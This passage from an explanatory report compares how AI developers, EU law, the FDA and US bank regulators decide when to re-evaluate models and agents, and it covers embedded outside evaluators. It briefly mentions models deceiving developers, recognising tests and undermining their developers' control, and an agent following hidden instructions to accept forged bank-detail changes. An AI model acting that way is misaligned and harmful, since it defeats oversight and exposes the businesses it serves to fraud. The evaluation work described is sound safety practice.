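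A model released just after a report's coverage date could therefore go about seven months without appearing in a Risk Report, if Anthropic judged that it was not significantly more capable. It would still have a system card, the document that accompanies a release. A new Risk Report must describe each model's evaluations and their results, but the policy sets no maximum age for those results, so the report could contain only earlier test results.

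### Judged gains at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties assessment to deployments and judged gains in capability. It requires assessment of every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and of agents that substantially advance what AI can do, including important ones used only inside the company. A significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing users to fine-tune it, also requires a new assessment if the earlier one no longer reasonably applies, as does a minor update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

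The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes scalable tests that OpenAI introduced to keep up with more frequent updates. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and management decides. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capability need them during development. OpenAI (2026) said in May this framework was still the foundation of its approach, and published a second document relating its practices to EU and California law.

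On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in an upcoming model, Astra. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A six-month re-evaluation rule would have been far too slow here, but OpenAI could make that judgement only because it was already running the tests.

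Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets out two levels of testing. The company conducts a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google, except for some small, low-risk releases. After later rounds of training, it checks various versions of the model for new abilities or material improvements, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. It repeats the full assessment if the gains could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

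The framework also sets alert thresholds slightly below the capability levels that Google DeepMind considers dangerous. These are meant to give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind may test more often, or move the thresholds, if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. This approach serves much of the same purpose as the old sixfold rule, but outsiders can no longer calculate when a test is due. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes parts of the update but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

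A company that relies on judgement can account for changes that a compute count would miss, such as a better harness, but it also has more room to decide that an inconvenient assessment is unnecessary. With a published compute multiple, an outsider who knew how much computation a company had used could at least have pointed out a missed test.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, combines re-evaluation triggers that require judgment with a fixed interval. Its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training compute therefore helps determine which models the chapter covers, but it is not the main trigger for later assessments.

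A company that signs the chapter gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code gives several examples:

- Further training, additional tools or more computation per task have materially changed what the model can do.
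- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New findings cast doubt on the earlier evaluations, or much better methods of evaluation have appeared.

The last example covers a model that stays the same while the evidence about it gets weaker. If the company deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. For other changes, it must finish the assessment within a reasonable time after learning of them.

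The company must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception works only if the company can detect changes. A company that relies on a small benchmark may miss a five-point gain and wrongly conclude that nothing has changed.

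The Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties fall on the model's provider and rarely pass to a company that builds an agent with the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The accounting firm could add fifty tools and thousands of notes without using any training compute.

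### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover more of the agent, because they apply to the whole system. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, but Zara, the job-interviewing agent, probably would be if employers used it to evaluate candidates in the EU, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

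Suppose Zara's provider adds a tool that scores candidates' facial expressions. This could be a substantial modification even if the language model stays the same, and it might also break the Act's ban on most emotion recognition at work. A faster video connection would probably not count as a substantial modification. An employer that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's duties.

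Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in the documentation for the first assessment. An agent's growing memory could qualify for this exception, but relying on it would be risky if the provider had described only how the agent stores notes and not how far its behaviour could change as a result.

Post-market monitoring is meant to catch what this rule doesn't cover. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that the system still complies. The provider must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner in the most serious cases. The Act sets no general interval for repeating the tests. Certificates from outside assessors expire after at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, but recruitment systems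 normally have no such certificate because they go through an internal assessment.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on recruitment and similar uses, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The original dates apply unless the amendments have become law, which a provider can check in the consolidated text.

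### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed method for changes that a manufacturer can foresee. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again each time. The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

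1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing each new version and releasing it, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, and the company wants to retrain it every quarter on scans from more hospitals. Its plan requires testing each new version on 600 scans of confirmed strokes kept out of training. The company may release a version only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its detection rate is at least 88%.

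In the first quarter, the retrained software finds 552 of the 600 strokes, or 92%. The 95% confidence interval is about 89.8% to 94.2%, so the company can release it. In the second quarter, a new version finds 534, or 89%. That is above the required minimum, but the lower end of the interval, about 86.5%, is below it, so the company has to keep the earlier version. If the company later wants the software to detect brain tumours as well, it needs a new application, because that is a different medical use.

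The fixed limit also prevents the kind of gradual decline that the accounting firm's ten small edits caused. A real plan would also set a limit on false alarms, because software could find every stroke by flagging every scan.

The method works only if the manufacturer controls the change. If a provider replaced a model overnight that the software used through an API, the new version would reach patients before the manufacturer could run the protocol. The manufacturer would need an agreement with the provider to prevent such changes, or would have to run its own copy of the model.

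### US banks and agentic AI

US banking regulators have instead moved towards less specific rules. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for a review of each model at least once a year. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that the guidance led banks to spend heavily on periodic validation and documentation, and that banks were applying it more rigidly than regulators had intended.

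The replacement, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which took effect on 17 April 2026 and sets no interval for validation. When to validate depends on factors such as the model's purpose, its data, and how often and how much it changes. Banks would generally validate a model before first using it and then monitor whether it still performs as expected. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices.

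A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", which is also a good reason to test them more often. The same footnote tells banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls, so they still cannot ignore the risk. But the exclusion means that a bank has more specific federal guidance on validating an ordinary statistical model of loan defaults than on validating an agent that makes payments.

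The boundary could be awkward in practice. Suppose a lending agent consults a conventional credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but not the agent, which decides when to consult the model and what to do with the answer. The credit model could pass every validation while a change to the agent's prompt made the agent ignore the model's warnings. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

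### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Responsible party | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A model judged significantly more capable, or riskier in internal use | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; 30 days for a riskier internal model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A published risk analysis |
| OpenAI's framework | A new frontier model or agent, materially new conditions of use, or an unexpected gain | No fixed interval | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level |
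| Google DeepMind's framework | First external release, or a later material gain | No fixed interval; checks after further training | Google's governance bodies | A full assessment, and safeguards if the model reaches a listed level |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to doubt the case for acceptable risk | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Model provider | A new risk assessment and an updated report |
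| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Continuous monitoring, with no general test interval | System provider, or whoever makes the change | A new conformity assessment |
| FDA change plan | A modification to the device | Set in the plan | Manufacturer | Release if it passes the planned tests; a new application for significant changes outside the plan |
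| US bank guidance | Model changes or worsening performance | No fixed interval | Bank | Possible adjustment or redevelopment; agents are excluded |

The developers' policies are voluntary, so a company that breaks its own rule mainly risks its reputation, unless the law requires what it promised. Anthropic commits to having an outside party check about once a year whether it has followed its policy's main procedures.

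### Whether the rules reach tools and memory

A trigger set at a compute multiple is based on the assumption that training is the main source of change. A calendar rule works for changes from any source, but it can be months late. The Act's rule on substantial modification and the FDA's plans are designed for changes that somebody makes deliberately. None of these triggers would reliably have caught the three bugs in Anthropic's serving software in 2025.

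The developers' frameworks are also designed mainly to detect increases in dangerous ability. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, the agent performed slightly worse, but a catastrophic-risk policy would not have required a new assessment. The rules for high-risk systems, medical devices and bank models are more useful to someone who needs an agent to stay accurate, because they also cover declines in performance.

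Some of the rules cover new tools fairly well. The Code of Practice lists them as a possible reason to update a Model Report, and OpenAI's framework covers agents and significant new features. Google DeepMind tries to give a model suitable tools and enough computation during its assessments, so that the results cover systems people are likely to build later. But its routine check follows a round of training. If an outsider found a harness that raised the model's score by 40 points, that would not trigger the check, and Google DeepMind would have to learn of the gain through its other monitoring.

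Changes in an agent's memory are harder for these rules to cover. An agent's notes usually build up on a customer's computers after release, where the model's provider may never see them. If the invoice agent learned from its notes to accept changes to bank details, the model would still be the one its developer had assessed, and the developer would have no reason to update its report. Post-market monitoring under the AI Act could catch such a change in a high-risk system, but only if the provider collected data that showed it. For most agents, only the operator can observe the whole deployment, and the operator has the fewest duties under these rules.

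### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have traditionally received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm inside the company long before release, and too narrow, because the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, also cites models' ability to recognise tests as another reason for concern.

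In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team of outside evaluators from METR continuing, employee-like access, and the team will publish its risk assessments (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six-member team's conclusions. But it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

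OpenAI's access is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four assessors, each with its own subject:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR will first examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. A second assessment will test OpenAI's monitoring.
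- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

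The terms for publication matter as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the agreement. It should help readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to check.

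Standing access could catch changes that scheduled tests miss. An evaluator who can follow a model through training might notice a new ability weeks before release, and one who can read internal records might learn that a company has weakened a safeguard. OpenAI's pilots provide less of this access because they are short and limited to agreed subjects. Even an excellent first assessment by METR could provide no information about a different training run. Apollo's findings will go out of date like any other test result once its four months end, unless OpenAI renews the arrangement.

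Evaluators with access still need to repeat their measurements. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reports. If METR changed its tests every month, it might learn a great deal about Anthropic but be unable to tell whether a particular risk had grown.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. That could make frequent checks affordable, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's money may find it harder to publish unfavorable results.

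Even an evaluator with full access to Anthropic or OpenAI would not see the accounting firm's prompts, tools or saved notes. The evaluator might find that a new model was more likely to follow instructions hidden in documents, which would be a good reason for the firm to retest. The firm itself would still have to test whether its agent would act on a forged request to change a supplier's bank details.
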